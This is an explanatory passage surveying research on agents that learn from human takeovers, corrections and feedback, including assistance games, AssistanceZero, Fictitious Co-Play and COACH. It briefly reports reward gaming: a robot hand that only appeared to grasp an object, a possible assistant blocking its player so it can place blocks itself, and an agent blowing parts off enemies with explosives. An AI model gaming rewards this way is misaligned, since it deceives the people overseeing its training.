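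| Interpretation | Method | What the agent learns about the plug |
|---|---|---|
| A demonstration to copy | HG-DAgger | Hesitate, pull back, then line it up |
| A sign that what came before was bad | RLIF | Do not push against the rim |
| A preference | OHP-RL | Pull back rather than push, as long as pulling back still looks better |
| Mixed-quality data to filter | ROVE | Line it up, without the hesitation |
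| A hint for exploration | Q-OIL | Try what the person did and keep what leads to success |

RLIF gives a reward of −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step, and needs no reward from the task. Luo and colleagues use the example of a safety driver who brakes hard just before a collision. A car that copied the driver would learn to brake hard, but it would be better to avoid getting into that situation.

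Noticing a mistake is often easier than correcting it, so a weak corrector can train a strong agent. In a simulated walking task, the corrector was a program that walked badly, at about 20 per cent of the reference score, but judged well when to step in. The agent it trained with RLIF scored 103 per cent, while HG-DAgger reached 12 per cent with a corrector of the same quality. When the corrector stepped in at random, the RLIF agent scored only 19 per cent. On a real robot, 20 minutes of training with a person's takeovers taught the agent to insert a peg with 100 per cent success.

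The simulated corrector reacted to single bad actions, whereas the people in the Q-OIL study waited for progress to stall before taking over. A late takeover puts the penalty on the wrong step. Reinforcement learning can carry the penalty back to the original mistake (with a discount of 0.99, an action nine steps earlier can receive up to −0.91), but it can also penalize harmless steps in between. This may partly explain why RLIF failed to learn in the time available when Teegavarapu and colleagues tried it with four people.

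In OHP-RL, the program stores the human's action together with the one the robot was about to take. Training then moves the policy towards the human's action and away from the rejected one. The strength of this push in each situation depends on a learned gate, whose target is

σ(Q(s, human's action) − Q(s, agent's current action))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The push weakens as the agent's own action catches up with the human's. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, action values should lie roughly between 0 and 1, so the target can vary only between about 0.27 and 0.73. Even so, replacing the gate with a constant 0.5 reduced success at pressing a bell from 100 to 76 per cent.

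Learning from preferences also proved less sensitive to the quality of the corrections. In the sandbag task, OHP-RL succeeded 68 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent for a rival method that partly copies corrections. When Mo and colleagues had the operator move the robot only to a safe area, without showing it how to continue, OHP-RL's success rate fell to 52 per cent and the rival's to 30 per cent.

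ROVE deals with a humanoid robot that an operator controls by moving their own body while wearing a virtual reality headset. Even skilled operators hesitate or pull back a hand at the start of a takeover while they adapt to the robot's posture. The policy trained with HG-DAgger imitated these movements too, and it did worse on both test tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

ROVE marks the end of this adaptation period with a penalty of 500, compared with 1 for an ordinary step, so the situations leading up to it get low values. The value network also gives more weight to the better outcomes that followed each situation. The program then labels each stretch of movement by whether it turned out better than expected, and trains the policy with these labels. Over three rounds of play and correction, success rose from 45 to 80 per cent at wiping a whiteboard and from 56.7 to 86.7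 per cent at putting bread in a toaster.

No experiment has compared all five methods, and each of the newer ones did best in its own developers' tests. But the results consistently show that copying suffers most when corrections are poor. A method can also combine the interpretations, since different parts of a takeover carry different information. The timing suggests that something had gone wrong, the first moments may be mostly hesitation, and the rest may show how to recover. Q-OIL already combines exploration with a little copying.

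### Who decides when to intervene

A person who decides when to take over has to watch the robot all the time and may also have to do much of the work. In tests by Deng and colleagues, people controlled the robot for 34.3 per cent of its steps with HIL-SERL, and for about half when it was learning to fold a towel.

The agent can instead ask for help. *ThriftyDAgger* (2021) bases these requests on novelty and risk, within a budget for human help. Novelty and risk do not always occur together. A cup of an unfamiliar colour is probably harmless, while a robot that has often jammed a plug against a socket may be about to fail in a familiar situation.

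UniIntervene gives the decision to a second model that watches the agent. It estimates the value V of what the agent is doing and compares recent gains with the progress it would expect. Leaving out the discount on older steps, the risk is

R = (1 − V) × Σ (expected gain − actual gain)

summed over the last few steps. Suppose the expected gain is 0.02 per step. If V has stayed at 0.3 for ten steps, the shortfall is 0.2 and the risk is 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. The same pause at V = 0.9, when the task is nearly complete, gives a risk of only 0.02. The model therefore reacts to a lasting lack of progress, much as people did in the Q-OIL study.

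When the risk is too high, the model searches its records for a similar situation that ended well, then steers the robot towards the better position reached in that case. A human can still step in if this fails.

When UniIntervene was added to HIL-SERL, the share of steps under human control fell from 34.3 to 14.6 per cent. The average success rate rose from 81 to 88 per cent, but that is only seven more successes in 100 test attempts and could easily be chance.

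*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same group, again reports less human effort with UniIntervene than with HIL-SERL, but no gain in success. Both methods averaged 83.67 per cent success on five tasks, three of them the same kind as before. People controlled 54.0 per cent of the steps with HIL-SERL and 18.8 per cent with UniIntervene. Two of UniIntervene's five figures for human control are identical to those in the earlier paper, so the two comparisons may not be entirely independent.

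The new version, UniIntervene++, also learns when to return control. It can give control to the agent, to a program that guides the robot back to a demonstrated path, or to a program that carries out a plan written for the task. At regular intervals, it lets the agent act without help to measure how much the agent has improved. In a task where the robot moved a ring, the agent's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training.

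UniIntervene++ averaged 89.67 per cent success with people in control for only 0.77 per cent of the steps, but people and automatic assistance together controlled 56 per cent. When Lin and colleagues removed the program that carries out the task plan, success fell to zero on both tasks where they tried this. Much of the human work had shifted from correcting the robot to preparing its assistance in advance.

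### Corrections for robot foundation models

Many robots now start from a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements and has been trained in advance on data from many tasks. Demonstrations alone often do not prepare such a model for precise work. Deng and colleagues trained one, π0.5, on 20 demonstrations per task. It picked up an eggplant in 95 per cent of attempts but inserted a memory module in only 10 per cent.

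Researchers use corrections to improve these models in several ways. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes three methods. ConRFT combines imitation with learned action values, HAPO uses takeovers to steer the model away from unwanted movements, and RaC trains it on human corrections so that it learns to recover from mistakes. ROVE and an earlier method, RECAP, both retrain the model on labelled experience, but *ROVE* criticises RECAP for assuming that human corrections are good.

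Teegavarapu and colleagues left the large model unchanged and trained a small network to adjust its movements, using Q-OIL to learn from the corrections. They compared this network with a similar one that learned from the task's reward and copied the corrections but had no bonus. With Q-OIL, a two-armed robot put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 15 of 30 attempts, while the other version never succeeded. When pouring coffee beans from a test tube, Q-OIL succeeded in seven of ten attempts and the other version in three. Q-OIL also needed less human control. People controlled 18 per cent of steps in the bottle task, compared with 25 per cent for the other version, and 11 per cent in the bean task, compared with 24 per cent.

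The small network could change each joint's position by only about one degree at a time. This limit keeps the robot close to what the large model already does. Corrections can therefore make a grasp or insertion more precise, but they are less likely to teach a movement the model never attempts.

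## Playing as partners on a shared task

On a shared task, the person and the agent act at the same time, whereas during a takeover they share one set of controls and one waits while the other acts. The person may be trying to build a house or cook a meal rather than teach, so the agent has to work out what they want from how they play.

### Assistance games

An assistance game has two players, a human and an assistant, who act in the same environment and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal, written θ, that only the human can see. Both try to maximise

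J = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, human's action, assistant's action; θ) ]

The human chooses actions based on the situation s and the goal θ. The assistant has only the history of the game so far, including all the human's actions, and uses it as evidence about θ.

Suppose a player wants to build either a long cabin or a tower, and the agent starts out thinking both equally likely. In earlier games, people building the cabin put the next block beside the last one 80 per cent of the time, and people building the tower did so 40 per cent of the time. The player now puts a block beside the first stone. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a cabin becomes

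0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4) = 0.67

After a second block beside the first, it rises to 0.8.

Suppose a correct block scores 1 and a wrong one scores −3, because someone has to notice and remove it. If p is the probability that the player is building a cabin, a block that belongs only to the cabin scores p − 3(1 − p) on average. After the player's first block, this average is −0.33, so the agent does better to wait, which scores 0. After the second, it is +0.2, so the agent does better to build. A block that belongs to both houses scores 1 whenever the agent places it.

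The agent could also ask the player what to build. Suppose a question uses up one turn and lowers the score by 1 for the interruption, and the player has left to plant a garden, so the agent will get no more evidence unless it asks. With two turns left, building the cabin is worth 0.4 and asking is worth 0, so the agent should build. With ten turns left, building is worth 2, while asking and then placing nine correct blocks is worth 8, so on a job that long the agent should ask at the start.

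In this framework, the agent gains nothing by fooling the person, because its reward depends on the real goal. The robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object would have received no reward here. However, the agent needs an accurate model of how people act on their goals. If tower builders actually lay a wide base first, the agent in the example will confidently build the wrong house.

### AssistanceZero

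Earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a Minecraft assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Only the player sees the target house, which appears as a transparent blueprint. Both the player and the assistant can move, place blocks, break them or do nothing in a space of 11 × 10 × 10 cells. An action earns 1 if it brings the building a step closer to the target and loses 1 if it moves the building a step further away. There is no chat, so the assistant cannot ask the player questions.

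The researchers first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It could easily build a house it could see, but when the goal was hidden it learned to build almost nothing. Most early guesses are wrong, and the shared reward also depends on the blocks the player places, so the clearest pattern in the early data is that placing blocks loses points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the assistant might then learn to stop the player from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

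AssistanceZero separates predicting the goal from acting on it. A network with a memory of the game produces four outputs: which actions look promising, how much reward to expect, which block the target has in each cell, and what the player will do next. The program then looks ahead with a tree search adapted from AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered Go and chess. AlphaZero's search can rely on the game's rules and a clear test for who has won, but the assistant has no access to the player's next action or the goal, so its search uses the network's predictions of both.

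At each step of the search, the program picks an action for the assistant, samples a likely action for the player and works out the resulting situation. It estimates the reward for the assistant's action a by averaging over possible goals:

R̂(a) = Σ R(s, a; θ) × p(θ | history)

If the network gives a 70 per cent chance that a cell should contain stone, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Training moves the network's choices towards those the search favoured, and corrects its predictions of the target and the player's actions against the real ones. Once trained, the network did just as well without the search.

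This training takes far more games than people could play, so the assistant practises with a simulated player. Programs that only maximised reward were poor stand-ins because they built too fast, finishing about 80 per cent of a house in three minutes, compared with 25 per cent for people. Programs that imitated 18 recorded sessions by five people were too slow. The best stand-in used imitation to guide a search for good actions and built at close to human speed.

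The table shows results with simulated players on houses that the assistants had not seen in training. The two players differ in skill, so only rows with the same player are comparable.

| Simulated player | Assistant | House completed | Player's actions | Built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| Imitation only | Best PPO version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
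| Imitation only | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| Imitation with search | None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation with search | Imitator of a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Imitation with search | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitator was at some disadvantage because it had only nine recorded sessions from which to learn how an expert helper behaves. Before that, it had learned to predict a player's actions from 10,000 simulated games. The researchers did not compare AssistanceZero with an assistant trained on human preferences, partly because it is hard to judge a single action, such as a step to the left.

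They then tested the assistants with 16 real people. Each person built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varying order, alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human helper. Participants did not know which helper they had. They rated helpfulness on a five-point scale, giving the imitator 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. After someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it would break the others.

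All of this requires many known goals for training and a program that can check every block against them. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that one language model could play the user and another could judge the result when training chat assistants, but they have not tried it.

### Fictitious Co-Play

In the cooking game Overcooked, both players know from the start that the goal is to deliver as many soups as possible, but the agent does not know how its partner will go about it. Two people who meet in a corridor can pass each other if both step to their left or both step to their right. An agent trained only with copies of itself settles on one such habit and never meets a partner with a different one. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) call such agents "brittle and stubborn" partners. Training a group of agents together helps less than one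 might expect, because they tend to adopt the same habits.

Their solution, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately. Each plays with a copy of itself and begins from a different random starting point, so that the agents develop different habits. The method saves each agent untrained, halfway to its final score and fully trained, which gives 96 partners. A new agent then learns to play with all of them. The partners no longer change, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

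In tests with a simulated partner that imitated human play, the new agent's team delivered 10.6 soups per game, compared with 4.7 when the agent trained without the less skilled versions. With untrained partners, which act at random, leaving those versions out of training reduced the figure from 8.6 to 1.0.

Strouse and colleagues also had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each with a mixture of agents. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent scored highest, and people preferred it to every alternative, including an agent trained with a model of human play. Most of the other agents kept to one of the two cooking pots, while people and the Fictitious Co-Play agent used both about equally. Preferences did not always match scores. People clearly preferred the agent trained with a model of human play to one trained in a group, although the two delivered about the same number of soups.

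The method needs no human data because the reward is known and fixed. It would not help an agent find out which house someone wants to build.

Training with weak partners may also teach an agent to work alone. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) used a kitchen game where soups with mixed ingredients were worth more. Two scripted players scored 408 when they passed each other ingredients and 306 when they worked separately. A Fictitious Co-Play agent scored 295 with its simulated training partner, and people who played with it did not score much above 306. The researchers suspect that the agent learned not to count on help because a third of its training partners acted at random. If so, the weak partners that make the agent adaptable also make it miss chances to cooperate, as the agents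 in Biswas's experiment did when they ignored people's attempts to cooperate.

### Partners people prefer

People don't necessarily want the partner that scores the most. In *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025), 287 people played a game in which they and an agent caught moving targets for a joint score. The five agents followed hand-written rules and did not learn. One ignored the person and went for as many points as it could. The other four avoided any target the person was already chasing. Of these, one also kept to the opposite half of the screen, one paused before choosing a new target, and one went for the low-value targets.

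In pairwise choices, people picked the agent that ignored them only 20 per cent of the time when there were few targets and 23 per cent when there were many. They picked the agent that just avoided their targets 65 and 62 per cent of the time, and teams with that agent scored about as well as teams with the agent that ignored them.

The gap between the person's score and the agent's predicted which agent people would choose, but neither score did on its own. People minded falling behind the agent more than getting ahead of it. When targets were scarce, they also disliked agents that took targets they were chasing. People's ratings of the agents predicted their choices better than these measurements did, with at least 81 per cent accuracy compared with 62 per cent.

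Training a learning agent to be considerate is harder. In *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024) worked with Honor of Kings, a game between two teams of five. More of the 30 experienced players they surveyed cared about a high personal rating than about winning. When the researchers simply added a simulated partner's goals to the agent's reward, the agent followed the partner around for the whole game and won far less often, because it was getting credit for goals the partner would have achieved anyway.

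They therefore estimated how well the player would do with the original agent, and gave credit only for improvements on that:

gain = player's expected reward after the agent's action − player's expected reward with the original agent

The 30 players then tried the new agent in real games. The stronger half won 46.7 per cent of their games with it and 52 per cent with the original agent. The weaker half won 30 per cent with the new agent and 34 per cent with the original. But both groups did better on all four personal goals the researchers measured, and most players preferred the new agent.

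### Changing how an agent plays

Paleja and colleagues let people change the agent directly, whereas a considerate agent guesses what its partner would like. The agent's policy was a small decision tree, with rules such as what to fetch when a pot is empty. Fifty people, in five groups of ten, played four rounds in each of two kitchens. Between rounds, the first group could edit the tree, the second saw it after the agent had retrained itself, and the third could only look at it. The fourth group played with the same agent as the third but never saw the tree, and the fifth played with a Fictitious Co-Play agent.

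Looking at the agent's decision tree did not improve scores. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree did better than those who could only look at it, and they improved over the four rounds. In coactive design terms, observability helped little without directability. This is tentative, since each group had ten people. People familiar with decision trees improved more. The Fictitious Co-Play agent scored significantly higher than the editable agent in the kitchen that required cooperation, but not in the other. It started with a much stronger policy, because good decision trees are harder to train than good neural networks.

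Sony's researchers made a strong neural network steerable instead. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (Capobianco, van Seijen and colleagues, 2026), the agent's reward is

r = r(task) + θ₁r(style 1) + θ₂r(style 2) + …

Each style is a way of doing the task, such as fighting with traps or saving tyres, and its weight θ sets how much that style counts. This agent receives θ as an input, whereas an agent in an assistance game has to infer it. During training, the program varies the weights and rescores stored steps as if the player had asked for other styles. After training, a user can change the weights during a game.

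The main tests were 57,000 simulated battles in the adventure game Horizon Forbidden West, with 20 styles and 19 kinds of enemy. The agent mostly fought in the requested style, and it switched weapons on request in 3.5 steps on average, or about 0.7 seconds. Some styles hurt performance. As the weight on hand-to-hand fighting increased, the win rate fell from nearly 100 to 40 per cent. In the racing game Gran Turismo, saving as much fuel or tyre as possible slowed the agent by two to three seconds a lap but delayed the pit stop by up to 60 per cent.

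Programs chose the styles in these tests, so the results show that the agent can follow directions, but not whether players would find it a better partner. The designers also have to write a reward for every style in advance, and the agent may take a reward too literally. For example, when asked to remove parts from enemy machines, it learned to blow several off at once with explosives.

### Turn-taking and free interaction

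Agents based on language models can talk to their partners as well as watch them. In *Collaborative Gym*, Shao, Samuel and colleagues (2024) gave a person and an agent a shared workspace for planning trips, analysing data or writing the related-work section of a paper. Either could edit the work or send a message at any time, and the program notified the agent when something changed.

Agents working with users simulated by GPT-4o often failed to finish within 30 steps. A GPT-4o agent finished 73.5 per cent of travel plans with a simulated user and 87.3 per cent alone, though the plans it finished with a user were better. With 99 real people, every session produced a result, because people made sure the work got done. They preferred the joint result to one the agent had produced alone in 86 per cent of travel plans, 74 per cent of data analyses and 66 per cent of related-work sections. The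 agent working alone had only the original request, so these figures also reflect what people added during the session.

People also took 21 to 32 per cent of their actions in the workspace instead of in messages. The agents communicated badly in 65 per cent of the real sessions and 80 per cent of the simulated ones, for example by working without saying what they were doing. These agents used models from 2024, so newer ones may do better.

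To test whether free interaction helps, Shao and colleagues made a version in which the person and the agent had to take turns. For each of two tasks, 20 professionals tried both versions with the same agent. In travel planning, satisfaction was 3.95 out of 5 with free interaction and 3.55 with turn-taking, while quality was nearly the same, at 0.84 and 0.81. In each task, 70 per cent preferred free interaction. A preference by 14 of 20 people could be due to chance, but the same split in both tasks makes that less likely.

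### Learning one person's standards

A partner could also carry what it learns from one task to the next. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) had 30 people each complete 20 tasks with an agent, either writing abstracts for research papers or making charts. People could send the agent messages and edit its plan, its work and the criteria for judging that work.

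For ten people, the agent kept written notes on their preferences and methods. For another ten, the program retrained the agent's network to favour the final version of each piece of work over the agent's first attempt. The last ten worked with an agent that did not adapt.

The researchers measured what share of the person's criteria the agent's first attempt met, before it had received any feedback on that task. For abstracts, the share rose from 81.7 per cent with an unadapted agent to 85.4 per cent with notes. For charts, it rose from 77.0 to 86.9 per cent. Retraining gave similar improvements. Both methods also improved results on 30 new tasks, by 2.2 to 5.0 percentage points.

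Most of the benefit came from things people did besides sending messages. Wang and colleagues used the recordings of the last ten people to test two kinds of notes, one based on everything a person did and the other based on messages alone. Notes from the full record improved charts by 9.2 points and abstracts by 4.1, while notes from messages alone improved them by 1.6 and 1.1. Someone who moves a chart's legend shows the agent where it should go, which may be hard to put into words.

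For abstracts, agents learned more than 70 per cent of what people taught them about terminology and surface form, but less than half of what they were taught about framing the problem or fitting the text to its context. For charts, they had trouble learning what to highlight.

These scores come from a language model that checked the work against criteria drawn from each person's sessions. The people did not grade the adapted agents' first attempts. About 70 per cent of the criteria were shared by most other users. The agents improved more on the personal criteria (6.2 to 19.6 points) than on the shared ones (0.3 to 8.8 points).

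## How trainer and agent change each other

An agent that learns a person's standards may also change them. GUIDE's trainers, for example, seem to have become stricter as training went on. The feedback then depends on the agent's history as well as what it has just done, and a learning algorithm that ignores this history can learn the wrong thing from the feedback.

### The virtual dog

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people recruited online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without stepping on green ones. After every step, participants gave feedback on a slider from −50 (the harshest punishment) to 50 (the greatest reward), where 0 meant doing nothing.

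The researchers had scripted the dog's behaviour, so it did not actually learn. The first two rounds differed between participants, but in the third and last, everyone saw the dog take the same detour, which avoided the green cells but was not the shortest safe route. The table shows how participants rated the first step of that final round.

| What the dog did in the first two rounds | Mean feedback | Median feedback |
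|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green cells | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the same detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to praise the detour if it was an improvement and criticise it otherwise. Feedback from the group that saw an improvement differed clearly from that of each other group (p < 0.01), but the evidence that it was positive at all was weaker (p < 0.05 in a one-sided test). The researchers had also told participants in advance whether their dog was "bad", "alright" or "good", so some of the participants' expectations came from the instructions.

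A similar effect occurs when people see two different agents. In *Yesterday's Reward is Today's Punishment*, Ramesh, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran six experiments in which 900 people watched agents play Atari games and rated them from 1 to 5. In all three games, people rated a middling agent higher if they had just watched a weak one, and lower if they had just watched a strong one. When the researchers displayed the score in Pong, watching the weak agent first still raised the next agent's rating, but the effect of the strong one was no longer significant. Watching another agent first made no difference in Pong when the rated agent was 80 per cent of the way through its training.

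Ramesh and colleagues then simulated trainers who underrated an agent because of its past performance. In the worst case, this reduced the agent's performance by 98 per cent.

### COACH

MacGlashan's group concluded that feedback is closer to a judgement of improvement than to a fixed score. Reinforcement learning already has a quantity for this, called the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the action value, and V is the average value of the actions available in that situation, weighted by how often the agent's policy chooses each one.

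Suppose at one junction in the maze, a step east is worth 5 and a step west is worth 1. An agent that picks each half the time averages 3, so a step east earns praise of +2. Once it goes east three times out of four, its average is 4 and the same step earns +1. When it always goes east, its average is 5 and the step earns 0. The praise fades because the agent has learned, even though a step east is still worth 5.

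The advantage can also change sign, as the feedback did for the dog. For example, the route through the green cells might be worth 1, the detour 3 and the shortest safe route 5. The detour's advantage is then about +2 for a dog that nearly always walks through the green cells, and about −2 for one that nearly always takes the shortest safe route.

This only partly matches people's behaviour. A dog that always takes the detour should get 0 for it, but participants gave −18.3, lower even than the rating after a good start. They seem to have compared the dog with the best possible route as well as with its own past.

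COACH, short for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans, uses the trainer's feedback directly as the advantage. In an ordinary actor-critic method, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates how much better or worse than expected they turned out. In COACH, the person takes the critic's place. After feedback f on action a, the program changes the policy's adjustable numbers, θ, by

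Δθ = α × f × ∇π(a|s) / π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability of choosing the action, ∇π(a|s) is the direction of change in θ that raises this probability fastest, and α sets the step size. Dividing by the probability stops actions from becoming more likely just because the agent chooses them often. Positive feedback makes an action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback leaves the policy unchanged.

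MacGlashan and colleagues argue that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback matches the advantage on average. Trainers would need to know the agent's policy to give such feedback exactly, but in practice they have to guess it from what they see. COACH can behave sub-optimally even when the feedback matches the advantage.

### How praise can undo good behaviour

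TAMER learns to predict the trainer's feedback, so it can go wrong when praise weakens. Suppose a robot predicts feedback of 4 for staying still and 3 for moving forward, and therefore stays. The trainer, now used to this, gives a mild +1. If TAMER moves its estimate halfway towards the new number, the estimate for staying falls to 2.5 and the robot starts moving forward, so the praise has made staying less likely. Under COACH, the same +1 would have made staying more likely.

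MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot. They used many quick rewards to teach it to stay when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they rewarded it once for staying, it moved forward.

They also compared the methods in a simulated grid with three kinds of feedback, running each combination 99 times. When the feedback was the exact advantage, COACH did best. TAMER did not improve at all within 100 rounds in 29 per cent of runs, and Q-learning, a standard method that adds up future reward, still did poorly after 100 rounds in 14 per cent.

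TAMER did slightly better than COACH with fixed praise for each correct step, while Q-learning tended to avoid the goal so it could keep collecting praise. Q-learning did best when the only feedback was a reward at the goal and penalties for bad cells. Each method therefore did best with the kind of feedback it assumes, and the results for exact advantage are the most favourable to COACH.

COACH learned five behaviours on the robot in under two minutes each, and two of them built on simpler ones. For example, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and then gave it a large reward of +4. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without the ball.

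This worked because the +4 button credited actions much further back than the ordinary button did. The robot made a decision every 33 milliseconds. With the ordinary button, the weight on a decision shrank by 5 per cent for each step into the past, so a decision made one second earlier kept about 21 per cent of its weight. With the +4 button, the weight shrank by 0.01 per cent per step, so a decision made ten seconds earlier kept about 97 per cent.

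TAMER learned the three simple behaviours but neither of the others. The only trainer was one of the researchers, who chose techniques that suited COACH, so the test shows what a skilled trainer can do with COACH but not how a novice would fare. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) later extended COACH.

### Fatigue or higher expectations?

Trainers in several studies gave less feedback as training went on. If feedback works like the advantage, the decline happens because the agent has improved and there is less to praise. A simpler explanation is that trainers get tired.

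Fatigue cannot easily explain the results with the virtual dog, because all three groups had trained it for the same number of rounds. Tired trainers would also probably give weaker or less frequent feedback, rather than switch from praise to criticism. But fatigue could explain much of the fading of feedback in longer sessions, where the agent becomes more skilled as the trainer gets more tired.

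Making the agent perform worse late in a session can help show whether trainers give less feedback because they are tired. Knox, Glass and colleagues did something close to this in *How humans teach agents*, using TAMER agents learning Tetris. When the trainer's feedback became less frequent, the agent began choosing moves it estimated to be worse. Trainers of these agents gave more feedback overall, so at least some of those who had reduced their feedback were not too tired to give more. It was unclear whether the extra feedback made the agents play better.

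This is not conclusive, because even a tired person may react to an obvious mistake. A break in the middle of the session would be a useful additional test. Trainers should praise more after the break if they had been tired, but not if they had come to take good play for granted.

In another experiment, Knox and colleagues told 27 students that the agent was learning from their feedback and 30 others that they were critiquing a recording. The two groups gave feedback about equally often, and their agents played about equally well. The researchers had mostly expected the students who knew they were teaching to give much less feedback once the agent was doing reasonably well.

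### The kitchen game

People also change how they teach as they work out how the agent learns. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal studied this with a game in which 18 people taught a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie had to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. Participants could not tell her what to do, only send a positive or negative message with the mouse about the situation in general or a particular object.

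The instructions described these messages as feedback, but many people used them to suggest what Sophie should do next. Fifteen of the 18 people rewarded the empty bowl or tray while it was still on the shelf. There was no achievement to reward yet, so they probably meant "pick this up". For eight people, fewer than half of their messages about objects concerned the last object Sophie had used.

The learning algorithm could not interpret these hints because it treated every message as a judgement of what had just happened. If Sophie had just put down the spoon and the trainer rewarded the bowl, the algorithm attributed the reward to putting down the spoon. Correcting for reaction time cannot solve this credit assignment problem, because the feedback refers to an action the agent has not taken yet.

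Participants partly adapted to the algorithm. Many stopped sending messages about particular objects and explained in interviews that these messages had not seemed to work. They were right, because the program handled all messages the same way.

The amount of feedback rose over the first three quarters of training, whereas fatigue or fading praise would have made it fall. Trainers often could not see Sophie's progress until she failed and started again, when she might suddenly do much better. They reported giving more feedback once they realised it was helping. This timing does not suit the algorithm, which benefits more from early rewards than from late ones. The rise also shows that the advantage is an incomplete model of human feedback, because it ignores whether the trainer thinks the feedback has any effect.

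Thomaz and colleagues suggest that agents should reveal more of their internal state, for example through gestures. They also propose that the agent undo its last action after criticism where it can, such as by putting an object back down. The trainer would then see at once that the agent had registered the criticism, instead of concluding that the agent ignores criticism and giving up on it.

### Watching Pac-Man learn

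The benefit of seeing what an agent has learned is easier to measure if some trainers never see it. In *Batch versus Interactive Learning by Demonstration*, Zang, Tian and colleagues had 20 people teach an agent to play a small version of Pac-Man by showing it how. One group demonstrated 30 games without seeing the agent play, and the agent then practised alone for 60. The other group demonstrated 15 games, the agent practised out of sight for 30, and the group then watched it play 45 more. When it played badly, they could rewind the game and demonstrate what it should have done, up to 15 times.

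The interactive group's agents scored higher by the end (p = 0.023 after the last game), even though its members gave only 24 demonstrations each on average. These agents beat the game 88 to 96 per cent of the time. Everyone in the interactive group could estimate how good their agent was, and their estimates were about right. Half of the other group felt unable to give an estimate.

Seventy per cent of the interactive group said they had changed how they taught, and their demonstrations had in fact changed. Trainers whose agents started out worst changed their teaching the most. Their agents improved fastest after about 60 games, when the new demonstrations made up a substantial part of the training data.

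Zang and colleagues attribute the improvement to people adapting to the agent. But the interactive group's corrections also started from positions where the agent had gone wrong, and DAgger shows that training on such positions helps even when the expert does not change strategy. Adding a third group that demonstrated from the same positions without watching how the agent got there could have separated the two effects.

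### Adaptation on both sides

In these experiments, either the agent followed a script or the researchers mainly studied how people changed. *A Computational Model of Teacher-Student Co-Adaptation* (Balzan, Santos and colleagues, 2025) models both sides with simulated teachers and students. The task resembles the game Guess Who?, in which players identify a character from features such as hair colour. The teacher reveals one of 15 features at a time until every student in a group of 30 has identified the target. Each student cannot see five of the features, and the teacher does not know which five.

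The teacher uses students' reports to learn which features each group can see. For every feature, it starts with one imaginary "yes" and one imaginary "no", which gives an estimated probability of 1/2 that the group can see it. After three real reports that students cannot see hair colour, the estimate for that feature falls to 1/5, so the teacher becomes less likely to choose it. Students can also ask about a feature when the teacher's choices are not helping. Balzan and colleagues call this combination of teacher learning and student questions full co-adaptation.

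After the teacher had taught 40 targets, full co-adaptation took an average of 9.12 steps. Three methods in which only the teacher chose what to reveal took 2.65, 2.75 and 4.56 more steps on average. Every student eventually reached the right answer under all four methods.

Most of this gain came from letting students ask questions. A version with questions but no learning about the group took 9.72 steps, so the teacher's adaptation saved only another 0.60 steps. Adaptation without questions could do harm if the teacher stopped when it judged that the students had enough information. In that case, 99 per cent of the most common type of student found the answer, but only 14 per cent of the others did.

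The model gives a reason to let an agent ask for information that its trainer has not thought to give, but it is less informative about how much time this would save in practice. In the model, both sides follow fixed rules and only their beliefs change, whereas a real trainer may also become stricter, lose interest or change their mind about the goal.

Researchers who study real people have not agreed on how to measure such effects. In *Mapping Human-Agent Co-Learning and Co-Adaptation*, Kumar, Chen and Wang (2024) reviewed about 80 papers published before January 2024. They found that researchers use "co-learning" and "co-adaptation" interchangeably, although their meanings can differ. In one definition they cite, co-adaptation is the stage in which partners adjust to the task and to each other, while co-learning also includes using communication to sustain what works.

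The review classed 69 of 82 papers as studies of two-way adaptation. This share is high partly because the reviewers were looking for such work. The review lists no measure of team performance for about two dozen papers, some of which are purely conceptual. Better team performance would not by itself show co-learning, because the agent may have done all the improving. *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* calls for measuring changes on both sides, including whether people keep what they have learned after the agent stops helping.

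### Can people tell whether their feedback helped?

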